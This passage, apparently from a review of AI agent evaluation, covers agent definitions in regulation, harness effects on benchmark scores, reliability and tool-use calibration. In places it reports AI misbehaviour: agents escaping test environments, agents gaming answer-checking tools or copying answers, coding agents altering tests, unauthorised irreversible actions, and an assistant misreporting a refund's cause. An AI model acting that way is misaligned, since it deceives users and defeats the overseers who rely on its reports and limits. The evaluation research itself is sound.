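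The warning is valid within limits, but none of the quoted official definitions sets a numbered threshold. A level 3 system would also still face some regulation, because laws such as the AI Act cover AI systems in general. The gap would arise only if lawmakers added special duties for agents and limited them to highly autonomous ones.

The index offers better evidence against such a threshold. Staufer and colleagues place Claude Code at levels 1 to 4, depending on whether the user has it plan or lets it act without approval. Agents on HubSpot's business platform are at levels 1 to 3 while a customer designs them, and at level 5 when a change in the data triggers them. If a law covered only level 4 and above, the same product would move in and out of scope whenever somebody changed a setting. Lawmakers could avoid this by classifying each product by the highest level it allows, but some developers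 might then face strict duties for a mode that few people use.

Osmond and Jego argue that autonomy isn't a matter of levels and that a model either runs in a loop with tools or doesn't. That is true of the loop, but people can still approve every call, a few calls or none, and the degree of approval affects how much harm gets through. Their proposed definition includes "minimal human intervention once objectives are set". A coding agent that asked before each edit might fall outside it, which would recreate the gap they warn about.

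### Regulating effects without the word "agent"

Lawmakers could avoid the definition and regulate what a system can do. For example, they might require any software that can pay out money without a person's approval to record each payment and have a way to reverse it. The rule would apply to the refund assistant whether a programmer had written it as a loop or as a workflow, which is reasonable because a mistaken refund costs the shop the same either way. It wouldn't apply to a thermostat, which can't pay anyone, and nobody would have to decide whether the thermostat has goals.

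Osmond and Jego support part of this approach. They want regulators to look at tool permissions, access controls and how a system is isolated from others, all of which inspectors can check, rather than at a model's supposed reasoning or judgement. But Osmond and Jego also claim that an agent's behaviour is strictly bounded by its instructions, its permissions and the code around it. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 give reason to doubt that the intended limits always hold, so an inspector would have to test the permissions as well as read them.

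A rule based on effects would cover a lot of ordinary software, including payroll programs that have worked correctly for decades. It could also miss harms that don't involve a state-changing call, such as a recommendation system gradually shifting its users' opinions. The overly broad coverage is easier to fix than the missed harms. Lawmakers could use effects to decide which systems the rule covers, and the loop to decide how much testing each one needs. A fixed program would need less testing because it has far fewer possible sequences of steps than a model that chooses its own.

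### Evidence for a cut-off

The right cut-off depends on its purpose, but evidence can help to choose it. For an index, the relevant evidence is how much the findings depend on the definition. If Staufer and colleagues published the reason for each of the 65 exclusions and documented the excluded systems too, anyone could recalculate the disclosure figures with a minimum of two tool calls instead of three, or with specialised coding agents included, and see how much they changed.

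A security regulator would need incident records for systems with and without write access. The index lists known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of its 30 systems, but all 30 have write access, so it can't show whether search-only systems cause fewer problems. Write access is probably the wrong criterion for privacy anyway. According to Osmond and Jego, the UK's data protection regulator worries about systems that have access to more personal data than they need, which can easily include a read-only assistant.

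A cut-off based on autonomy makes sense only if human approval prevents harm. Developers could test this by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without approval, and counting the harmful tool calls that go through in each case.

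## Whether an evaluation measures the model or the whole system

Companies usually report an agent's test score under the name of its model. But if an agent coordinates tools, its score also depends on its instructions, which tools it has and how the harness runs them. Someone choosing a model therefore needs a different score from someone choosing a finished product, and a single percentage may not suit either of them.

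### Four scientific tasks and 432 configurations

Wiedmann and colleagues tested how much these other parts matter. They gave an agent four scientific tasks and a folder of specialist models, each trained for one kind of problem. The agent had to find the right model, prepare the data and write code to run the model. In one task, it estimated the redshift of 20 galaxies (how much the expansion of the universe has stretched their light) from images. In another, it classified 613 stretches of human DNA, and in a third, it predicted how 300 RNA molecules fold. In the fourth, it answered 152 multiple-choice questions on astronomy.

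They varied five factors in every combination.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Information | Nothing extra; the name of the right specialist; also how to load it; also a full recipe for the task |
| Reasoning | None; written out but discarded after each step; kept throughout |
| Verification | No request; a request to check the answer; also to report the expected score and the evidence; also not to submit without a convincing check |
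| Time | 5, 10 or 20 minutes |
| Model | Qwen3.5 with 35, 122 or 397 billion parameters |

This gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations for each task. The main experiment ran each configuration five times per task, for 8,640 runs in all. Further runs with two other models and an extra tool brought the total to 18,240.

The tasks use different scoring scales, so the researchers measured the share of the gap closed:

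*G* = (*S* − *B*) / (*R* − *B*)

Here *S* is the agent's score, *B* is the model's score when it answers alone, and *R* is the specialist's score. If a model scores 0.30 alone, the specialist scores 0.80 and the agent scores 0.60, then *G* is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.6. The agent has gained 60% of what the specialist could add.

The measure separates what the system adds from what the model could already do, but it overstates the system's performance when the model alone does very badly. On the galaxy task, always guessing the average redshift scores 0 and perfect estimates score 1. The model alone scored −2.70 and the specialist 0.75. The agents averaged −0.11, slightly worse than guessing the average, yet this counts as closing 75% of the gap between the model and the specialist.

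The formula also fails when the specialist is worse than the model, as on the astronomy questions. The model alone got 97% right and the specialist 67%, so an agent whose accuracy fell to the specialist's would have a perfect *G*. The researchers report plain accuracy for this task instead. The agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%, so judging the model's knowledge of astronomy by the agents' score would badly underestimate it.

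### Identical runs with different scores

About 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration, and the other 46% came from differences between configurations. These figures cover the three tasks for which *G* makes sense, and only runs that counted as genuine attempts because they beat a trivial answer by a set margin. Including the failed attempts raises the share from repeated runs to about 61%.

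A single run is therefore weak evidence about a configuration, and on some tasks even five runs are not enough. The typical margin of error for a five-run average was 13% of the gap between a trivial answer's score and the specialist's score on the DNA task, and 92% of that gap on the galaxy task.

To compare the five factors, the researchers divided the difference between each factor's best and worst averages by the typical spread between identical runs.

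| Factor | DNA | Galaxies | RNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Verification | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Information had the largest effect on all three tasks, and it also made runs cheaper and shorter. The size of this effect depends on how much the tester varies the information. The top level was a full recipe, and on the galaxy task every completed run with it matched the specialist. Without the recipe, between 66% and 92% of completed runs failed to beat a trivial answer by the required margin. A wider range of models would probably have increased the effect of the model, so the result doesn't show that instructions matter more than models in general. It does show that two scores are hard to compare if one agent had a recipe and the other had to work out the method.

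The factors also interacted. With more time, all three models finished more runs. The largest also closed more of the gap, but the average *G* of the two smaller models fell. The researchers suggest that an agent taking a wrong approach may use the extra time to continue with it. On the galaxy task without extra information, the average score fell from −0.43 with five minutes to −0.71 with twenty.

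### Asking for a check or supplying one

Verification came last in the main experiment, which varied only the prompt. The strictest wording hardly affected what the agents did. The share of runs that checked an answer against a reference rose from 19% to 22%, and about three quarters checked only the answer's format.

The researchers then gave two of the models a tool that scored the current answer against the correct solution. Reference checks roughly tripled, regardless of the prompt. The average *G* rose from 0.82 to 0.92 for the middle-sized Qwen model and from 0.87 to 0.89 for Step-3.7-Flash, a model from another company. Costs rose by 40% or more.

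No real deployment would have a tool with access to the right answer, so the gain in score is an upper limit. An agent could also use such a tool to search for the answer by trial and error. The researchers found signs of this in 4.4% of runs, and removing those runs barely changed the results. The change in behaviour is probably more useful to a tester than the gain in score. An agent that seldom checks its work may lack a way to do so, in which case the fault lies with whoever built the system.

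All three models in the main experiment belong to the Qwen family. Information also had the largest effect for Step-3.7-Flash, but for Claude Sonnet 5 time mattered more than information on all three tasks. The ranking of the factors therefore depends partly on the model. Sonnet 5 made less than half as many tool calls as the largest Qwen model and about a fifth as many errors, yet it closed slightly less of the gap, 0.83 against 0.87. The study covers only two sciences, leaves out memory and teams of agents, and varies the settings of one harness without testing another.

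### The same model in another harness

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared harnesses in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service, with 21,730 runs costing about $40,000 in total. On two benchmarks, harnesses designed for the task beat a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons, though the general-purpose harness was usually cheaper. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with one harness and OpenAI models with another. Two pairings of model and harness on that benchmark scored within about two percentage points of each other, but one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577.

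The clearest case came later, on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can use a scientific paper's code and data to reproduce the paper's results. The leaderboard's team had run every model in its own harness, CORE-Agent. Then an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, tried Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code instead. The team's post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* and the leaderboard's page on Princeton University's *Claude Code* results give these scores.

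| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.1 ranks first of the four in one column and last in the other. The benchmark has only 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's nine-point drop amounts to four tasks and could be partly noise. Opus 4.5's rise is 16 tasks, which is harder to attribute to noise. The team doesn't know the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. After the team corrected grading errors, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached 95%, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

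Other leaderboards show smaller differences. On *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, the top three systems all run Opus 4.5 and score 73%, 67% and 66%. Snorkel AI's MBABench 2.0 tests agents on building financial models in spreadsheets. OpenAI's Astra passed 15.8% of the benchmark's 101 tasks in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT, a difference of eight tasks.

Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* now lists 26,597 runs. The Princeton team has paused adding new models and is working on reliability instead.

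### The same task, five times

That work is in Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models on two benchmarks, one of general research tasks and one of airline customer service, and repeated every task five times. Their measure of outcome consistency for a task is

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Suppose the refund assistant handles the same double charge five times. If it succeeds four times, *p* is 0.8 and its consistency is 0.36. If it succeeds three times, its consistency is 0.04. It scores 1 if it always succeeds, and also if it always fails, so the measure means little unless accuracy stands next to it. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent solves 17% of tasks and has a consistency of 0.80, while one that solves 75% has 0.83.

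Rabanser and colleagues measure overall reliability by combining consistency with robustness (for example, whether an agent still succeeds when the tester rewords the task) and predictability (how well its stated confidence matches its results). They report safety separately because rare disasters could be lost in an average. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

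These results also describe models inside particular harnesses, because the researchers used one harness for each benchmark. Their own audit found flaws in the harness for the research tasks that could change a model's score. The harness had left the correct answers in a folder the agent could read, revealed the benchmark's name in file paths, and let the agent visit websites that hosted the answers, all of which could raise the score. It also lacked a piece of software, which lowered the score by making the agent fail every task with an Excel file. The team fixed these flaws before publishing its final results.

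### With and without tools

Some developers publish two scores for the same benchmark, one with tools and one without. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, got 56.8% right by reasoning alone and 64.7% with tools, according to a summary of Anthropic's tests also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*.

The extra 7.9 points may not come from web search alone, because the model "with tools" could also run code, and the harness shortened its history every 50,000 tokens so that it could continue for up to 3 million. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions, and a second model looked for runs that had found the answers online anyway, which were then counted as wrong. Another company's score "with tools" might involve a different search engine, a lower token limit and no blocked sites. The score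 without tools is easier to compare across companies, but few people who use an agent for research will turn its tools off.

The difference can be much larger when the task depends on handling files. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8% of the prompts in GDP.pdf, a benchmark of 100 real-world tasks with PDF documents. An internal harness raised this to 72.7%, and Python tools raised it to 87.6%. Run without tools, such a benchmark may mostly measure how well a model can read a PDF.

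Even a test without tools can measure more than one model. Fable 5 refuses some questions under Anthropic's safety policies, and a fallback setting passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when the older model's answers counted, but dropped significantly when testers scored refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. Counting the older model's answers is legitimate when the goal is to test what customers get with the fallback turned on. A researcher who wants to know what Fable 5 can do should leave those answers out.

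### Teams of the same model

A system may also contain several agents, and an evaluator may learn little about the group by testing one of them. In Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues' *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), a single agent and a team of nine, all running on the same Claude model, did the same work. The team had a manager, who could read the files but not edit them, and eight coders, who couldn't message one another.

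One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27, which at $4,000 each costs $108,000, or $1,080 per test patient. The agents therefore had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within budget.

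With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and between 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference, at 3 points, while the other models' teams did 12 to 17 points worse than their single agents. Neither a good score for the single agent nor a team's result on a different task therefore predicts how a team will behave.

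The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to someone else. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and fix it once they noticed. Across all the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher on average, but the difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. The explanation fits the news task less well, because the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

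Telling coders to review each other's work or giving everyone a group chat didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, who was a coder allowed to change any file. The model hadn't changed, so the improvement came entirely from how the team was organised.

Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the right one. That is debatable, because a team that missed more cases also spent less, though most people would agree with them about sepsis. They tested only Claude models, on tasks designed to make safety and savings conflict, so the gap may be larger or smaller in ordinary work.

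### The case for a fixed harness

Even if everything affects the score, testers can still compare models by giving each one the same harness, tools and time limit, so that only the model differs. If they evaluated only finished systems, nobody could tell whether a better score came from a better model. Kapoor and colleagues built their leaderboard partly because people had previously run four or more of its models in the same harness on only two of its nine benchmarks.

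There is also evidence that a simple shared harness can be good enough. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 did better than METR's own general harnesses with the same models. Opus 4.5 had nearly doubled its CORE-Bench score in Claude Code, but the two results are compatible because a specialised harness helps only to the extent that the harness it replaces was limiting the model.

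Testing models in the same harness doesn't necessarily make the comparison fair. All the Claude models ran in CORE-Agent, yet Opus 4.5 scored below Opus 4.1. The leaderboard's team had assumed that models and harnesses were only loosely connected, and now thinks this may no longer hold. If companies train models for their own harnesses, a neutral harness will increasingly measure how well a model works with unfamiliar software. That result is useful, particularly to businesses that build their own agents, but it doesn't show the most the model can do.

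The choice of design therefore depends on the question.

| Design | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several models in one harness | Which model works best in this harness? | The harness may suit some models better than others |
| Each model in its maker's harness | Which product performs best? | Nobody can tell how much is due to the model |
| One model in several harnesses | Which software should a builder put around this model? | The answer may change with the next model |
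| Every combination of parts | How much does each part contribute, and which depend on one another? | Cost |
| One agent against a team on the same model | Does working in a team change the result? | The answer applies to one kind of team |

For public leaderboards, a sensible compromise is to run each model twice, once in a shared harness and once in its maker's own. A model that does well in both is probably good. If the two scores differ widely, builders have reason to test the model in their own software before they switch. Running each model twice would double the cost, which can already be high. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one benchmark because they expected the runs to cost about $20,000.

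### What to report with a score

A score is interpretable if someone else could set up the same system and know what result to expect. An evaluation report should therefore name the exact version of the model and the company that served it. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice, and that others run compressed versions under the same name. The report should also include the version of the harness, the list of tools, what each tool is allowed to change, and the full instructions. For a team of agents, it should specify which agents could message which others and what each could edit.

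A report should give similar detail about its results, including how many times each task ran, how much the results varied, what the runs cost and how long they could take. In Wiedmann and colleagues' main experiment, 19% of runs ran out of time before submitting an answer, so an average over the completed runs would leave those runs out. A report should also state how it counted such runs, refusals and answers from a fallback model, and whether the agent could have found the answers online or in its own files.

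This description can be short. For the refund assistant, with invented numbers, it could read: "We ran 200 past complaints five times each. The assistant resolved 83% correctly on average, and 71% correctly in all five runs. It used the March version of the model in our own harness, with three read-only tools, one tool that can refund up to $100, and our refund policy in its instructions. It had two minutes per complaint and spent about four cents on each. We counted the 3% of runs that timed out as failures." A second shop with different software still couldn't expect 83%, but it would know which differences to test first.

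## Whether a correct result is enough

A success rate counts all correct results equally. If the refund assistant returns the correct amount, $40, the run is a success even if it took forty tool calls instead of four, or if the assistant never read the refund policy. Wang and colleagues think the tool calls matter even when the result is correct. Under their Theory of Agent, an agent should call an external tool only when it can't complete the task reliably by reasoning over what it already has.

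### The rule and four patterns of behaviour

An agent has no list of the tasks it can solve alone, so it calls a tool only if *p*, its estimated chance of succeeding without external tools, is below the threshold *α*.

An agent that overestimates *p* reasons when it should look something up, and may invent facts, while one that underestimates *p* makes unnecessary tool calls. Wang and colleagues describe four patterns among agents that complete their task. The refund examples in this table are invented.

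| Reasoning | External calls | What the refund assistant might do | Wang and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much | Many | Argues at length about whether the charges match, and looks up the same order three times | Brute force, because the agent neither trusts its own ability nor chooses its calls |
| Little | Many | Sends every subtraction to a calculator | Underestimates what it can do alone |
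| Much | Few | Speculates at length about the payment history before finally fetching it | Overestimates what it can do alone |
| Little | Few | Makes the three lookups and the refund, and does the arithmetic itself | Best, though an agent that cuts too much may stop early |

They write that "correctness with excessive tool use is still misaligned". In AI safety, "misaligned" usually means that a system pursues goals that conflict with what people want. An assistant that uses a calculator to add 40 and 40 isn't doing that. This test of alignment would also pass an assistant that stole customers' money, as long as it made only the tool calls it needed. Elsewhere in the paper they call agents that overuse tools "miscalibrated", which fits better because these agents have misjudged their own ability.

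### Stakes and costs set the threshold

Wang and colleagues leave *α* open and say that it may reflect risk tolerance, a preference for efficiency or the conditions of use. But a great deal depends on it. Suppose a call costs *c*, a wrong answer costs *L*, and the tool is always right. An agent that answers unaided loses (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and an agent that calls the tool loses *c*. Calling is therefore cheaper when

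*c* < (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*

so the best threshold is *α* = 1 − *c*/*L*. If a mistake costs $100 and a call costs $1, the threshold is 0.99. An agent that is 95% sure should then call, because answering unaided would cost it $5 on average. If a mistake costs only $2, the threshold is 0.5, and the same agent should answer, at an average loss of 10 cents. Nothing about the agent or its knowledge has changed. A pharmacist who is nearly certain of a dose still looks it up, and she is right to.

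Real tools also make mistakes. If the tool is right with probability *r*, the agent should call it when *p* < *r* − *c*/*L*. With a tool that is right 97% of the time, the first threshold drops from 0.99 to 0.96, and an agent that is 98% sure would be less likely to be right if it deferred to the tool. Reasoning also takes time and compute. If *k* measures these on the same scale as *c*, the threshold for a perfect tool becomes 1 − (*c* − *k*)/*L*, which is above 1 whenever *c* is less than *k*. The agent should then call the tool even if it is certain of the answer, much as Tetris players turn a shape on the screen because that is faster than turning it in their heads.

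The penalty for making a call can also change during a run. *Cognitive Friction* (Di Gioia, 2026) models an agent whose queries carry a larger penalty as the network fills up and time passes. The agent stops asking when even the best available query is worth less than its penalty. In a medical emergency, a test that was worth ordering in the first minute may not be worth waiting for in the twentieth.

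Wang and colleagues could account for all this by saying that a model solves a task "reliably" only if *p* is at least 1 − *c*/*L*. But then "epistemically necessary" means little more than "worth the cost". If "reliably" instead has a fixed meaning, such as being right nine times in ten, then under the norm the agent that is 95% sure may not spend $1 to avoid an average loss of $5.

They reply that the rule is most appropriate where the main concern is how efficiently an agent resolves uncertainty and how its intelligence develops. It isn't meant to minimise cost or delay, so a shop that just wants correct refunds is not their central case. They would accept some extra cost now because they think needless delegation suppresses a model's own reasoning. Much of the argument for a strict norm depends on whether that is true.

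### Does delegation stunt a model's reasoning?

Needless tool calls can't change a model's own abilities in most deployed systems, because the weights are frozen. The refund assistant is as good at arithmetic after ten thousand needless calculator calls as it was before. Such calls can affect the model's abilities only while a developer is training it, or if the developer later trains it on records of its use.

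Wang and colleagues describe a plausible way for training to harm a model's reasoning. Developers usually reward a model for the right answer, however it got there. If a dependable tool supplies that answer, calling the tool is the safest way to earn the reward. The model then seldom tries to reason its way to the answer, so training has little successful reasoning to reinforce. Wang and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without the ability the developer wanted. They report no experiment, however, and they describe a model's reasoning ability as "relatively stable" after its initial training on text, which would limit the harm.

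The closest evidence comes from Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to answer multi-step questions with a Wikipedia search tool, and rewarded correct answers regardless of how many searches they took. They tracked the questions that the model, at step 20 of training, had answered correctly with no search, one search or two. By step 240, the model searched substantially more for all three groups, and misleading search results led it to get some of the questions wrong.

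This supports the first half of the claim, that rewarding only the result encourages delegation. It doesn't show that the model became worse at answering alone, or that it would otherwise have improved. To test that, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same questions, penalise needless tool calls in only one, and then compare how well they answer without tools.

### Training models to make fewer calls

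Needless calls take time and cost money even if they do no lasting harm, and developers have tried to reduce them. In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) measured the problem with a tool overuse rate, the share of all questions that a model can answer without tools but calls a tool for anyway. If a model can answer 80 questions out of 100 unaided and calls a tool on 40 of those, its rate is 40%. On primary-school maths problems, the rate was 66% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for Mistral-7B. They also gave two agent systems 50 problems that needed no tools, and told them to use tools only when necessary. One, XAgent, still used its file system 35 times, and both took about ten times as long as the underlying model alone.

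To train models not to overuse tools, Qian and colleagues collected questions that mixed easy parts with hard ones. GPT-4o split each question into steps, marked which steps needed a tool and wrote down why. On average, five models trained on these examples made 24% fewer tool calls and performed 37% better. But Mistral-Small's accuracy on maths fell from 76% to 70%, and Llama-3.1-8B's overuse rate on harder maths problems hardly changed. Four of the five models made more calls than before when the user's request was vague, which was appropriate because the right tool in those cases was asking the user a question.

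OTC-PO, a 2025 training method from Wang and colleagues, includes a penalty for unnecessary tool calls in its reward. Chen and colleagues compared it with their own method and with Search-R1, which rewards only correct answers. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on multi-step questions.

| Training method | Correct answers | Searches per question | Correct answers per 100 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
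| Search-R1 | 45.4% | 3.16 | 14.3 |
| OTC-PO | 41.3% | 2.06 | 20.0 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 46.8% | 2.60 | 18.0 |

OTC-PO has the best ratio of answers to searches but the fewest correct answers, which is a good reason not to rank agents by that ratio. The penalty did almost no harm on single-step questions, where OTC-PO got 54.9% right with 1.02 searches and Search-R1 got 55.0% right with 1.41. It seems to do harm when a question needs several searches and the model has learned to avoid them. Chen and colleagues were comparing OTC-PO with their own method, so OTC-PO's developers might have got better results from it.

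During training, their own method identifies which searches the model needs. The model attempts each question several times with the search tool and several times without it. If any attempts without the tool succeed, the model learns from one of them. If only attempts with the tool succeed, it learns from the successful one with the fewest searches. The model needs both kinds of example to learn when to search and when not to. When the researchers left out the second kind, accuracy fell to 43.6%, below Search-R1's.

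### Whether models can tell when they need a tool

A model may make needless tool calls because it can't tell that they are needless, or it may be able to tell and make them anyway. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 kinds of task, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version. A model may need a tool because the numbers are too large, because it lacks a fact, or because a procedure has too many steps to trace reliably. Six models mostly overused their tools. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

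When the researchers told Qwen3-4B that tools were expensive, it skipped necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones, and it lost 2.5 times as much accuracy per skipped call on hard tasks as on easy ones. Llama-3.3-70B lost almost no accuracy under the same instruction. Asking a model to reason first about whether it needed a tool could be worse. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then didn't produce a valid call.

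The researchers next trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity just before it began its reply, whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that the model had failed unaided and one that it had solved, the classifier correctly identified the failed one 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Based on the classifier's prediction, the researchers then started the model's reply with a sentence saying either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by only 1.7%.

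The phrase "already know" may be too strong, because the classifier could be detecting large numbers or an unfamiliar kind of task rather than anything like the model's view of its own limits. It did nearly as well within a single level of difficulty, which is evidence against the simplest version of this objection, but each level still mixes many kinds of task. The distinction hardly matters if the goal is to reduce tool calls.

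*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026), which Hongru Wang co-wrote, separated the two explanations by first having 18 models name the tools that a task required and then letting them work on the task freely. Of the 1,076 tasks, 398 needed no tool. Qwen3-max passed 96% of these but made at least one tool call on 81% of them. On 42% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode on, correctly answered that no tool was needed and then called one anyway. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves a model's judgement about tools more than its ability to avoid unnecessary calls.

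Their figures also complicate the case for penalising needless calls. Six of the seven models that most often refrained from calling tools on those 398 tasks passed only 59% to 61% of them, while ten of the eleven that refrained least passed at least 83%. GPT-5 had the best combined score for judgement and restraint and a pass rate of 61%. The calls classed as needless may therefore have helped. Li and colleagues classified tools as necessary or not using a general rubric, with criteria such as whether a tool supplied live data or private information. They didn't test whether each model could do each task without tools, though according to the Theory of Agent this varies between models.

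### Comparing actions by their results

A cost-based evaluation determines which action would have turned out best, without using the word "necessary". Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, tried this by copying a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points. In each copy, the agent took a different kind of action (asking the user, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one) and then finished the task as usual. The researchers scored each result as success minus the interaction cost, minus a penalty for any irreversible action taken without the required authorisation. With equal weights, a success with an interaction cost of 0.3 scores 0.7, and a success with an interaction cost of 0.1 but an unauthorised irreversible action scores −0.1.

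SURE-Act, a small controller trained on the scores, picks the kind of action an agent should take next. On unfamiliar tasks it raised the benchmark's overall score by 0.02 to 0.06, but for two of the three models the margin of error included zero. Unauthorised irreversible actions became more common in every evaluation that reported them separately. When the controller directed the agent throughout, the score fell by 0.07, so the final version hands back control after picking the same kind of action three times in a row.

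The method addresses the right question, but its results are unstable. When the researchers repeated the scoring, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. A tester who marks a call as needless after reading a single trajectory makes the same sort of judgement with less information.

### Correct refunds without evidence

An agent can also make too few calls and still get the right result. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, give the example of a duplicate charge. Before refunding the second charge, an agent should establish that the charge is a duplicate, that the shop can still refund it, and how much it was. Reading the amount of the first charge doesn't establish the amount of the second, even if the two are equal. An agent that skips these checks may still refund the right sum to the right customer.

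Their benchmark has 656 cases from six areas, including customer service, healthcare and smart homes. A program checks each trajectory to see whether the agent obtained the required evidence before it changed anything. The researchers tested five models, each in its own company's harness and in a shared one. When the ten combinations only had to say whether a proposed action should go ahead, be blocked or wait, they were right 78% to 98% of the time. On 131 tasks that required one action, they fully succeeded 31% to 61% of the time.

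The main problem was that agents acted before they had all the evidence. This happened in 37% to 67% of the runs in which an agent acted, depending on the combination. When agents waited for the evidence, they acted correctly 93% to 100% of the time in nine of the ten combinations and 83% of the time in the other.

The researchers chose which evidence each case required without showing the agents the list, and an experienced clerk might consider some of the checks excessive. That objection applies less to a further experiment, in which the researchers made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 cases. Three combinations of model and harness acted less often, but still acted in about half of the runs. When the requester said that someone had already checked that record and found it satisfactory, the agents acted in only 6 to 10 of the 43 cases, perhaps because the assurance drew their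 attention to the missing record.

This standard conflicts with a strict reading of the Theory of Agent. Suppose the assistant has handled many duplicate charges and is 99% sure that the policy allows this refund. A developer who has trained it to avoid needless calls might be pleased if it skipped the policy lookup, but Lin and colleagues would fail the run. If the lookup costs one cent and a wrong refund costs $40, the assistant should check the policy unless it is at least 99.975% sure (1 − 0.01/40 = 0.99975), so 99% is not enough. A read-only call before a state-changing one is usually worth making, and a score that penalises extra calls should treat such checks leniently.

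### Cheating

A run can also succeed because the agent cheated. A coding agent might change the test its program was supposed to pass, or find the expected answers in a folder and copy them. The result looks correct, so the cheating raises the agent's success rate. The run may even look efficient, because an agent that reads the answer to a hard question from a file matches the Theory of Agent's best pattern. It makes one call, for information it couldn't have worked out, and does very little reasoning.

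### One refund, four verdicts

Suppose the refund assistant responds to the customer's complaint by looking up her order and fetching the payment history, which shows two $40 charges. It uses a calculator to work out that they were eleven seconds apart. Then it refunds $40 to her card and tells her that the shop did charge her twice and has returned the extra money. It never reads the refund policy, which does allow the refund.

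Lassiter and Bent describe a Tool Dexterity Index that can score the assistant's choice of tools. Over five opportunities, the assistant earns 3 points for the two lookups and the refund, and loses 0.5 if the unread policy counts as an overlooked tool. If the tester counts the calculator call as misuse, because the model can subtract without it, the assistant loses another point and scores (3 − 0.5 − 1)/5 = 0.3. If the tester considers the calculator a sensible precaution, the assistant scores (3 − 0.5 + 1)/5 = 0.7. How the tester judges the calculator call therefore affects the score more than the assistant's failure to read the policy.

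| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Pass | The payment system holds one refund, for the right amount, to the right card |
| Tool choice | 0.3 or 0.7 | The assistant used a calculator for a subtraction and overlooked the policy |
| Evidence | Fail | It changed the shop's accounts before establishing that the policy allowed this |
| Faithfulness to the user's goal | Pass | It answered her question truthfully and returned what she asked for |

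The last verdict can change while the others improve. Suppose the assistant makes the three lookups, does the subtraction itself and issues the refund, but tells the customer that her bank caused the problem. The payment system holds the right refund, the index is a perfect 1, and the evidence is complete. But the customer had asked whether the shop charged her twice, and an outcome check that covers only the money would miss that the answer was false.

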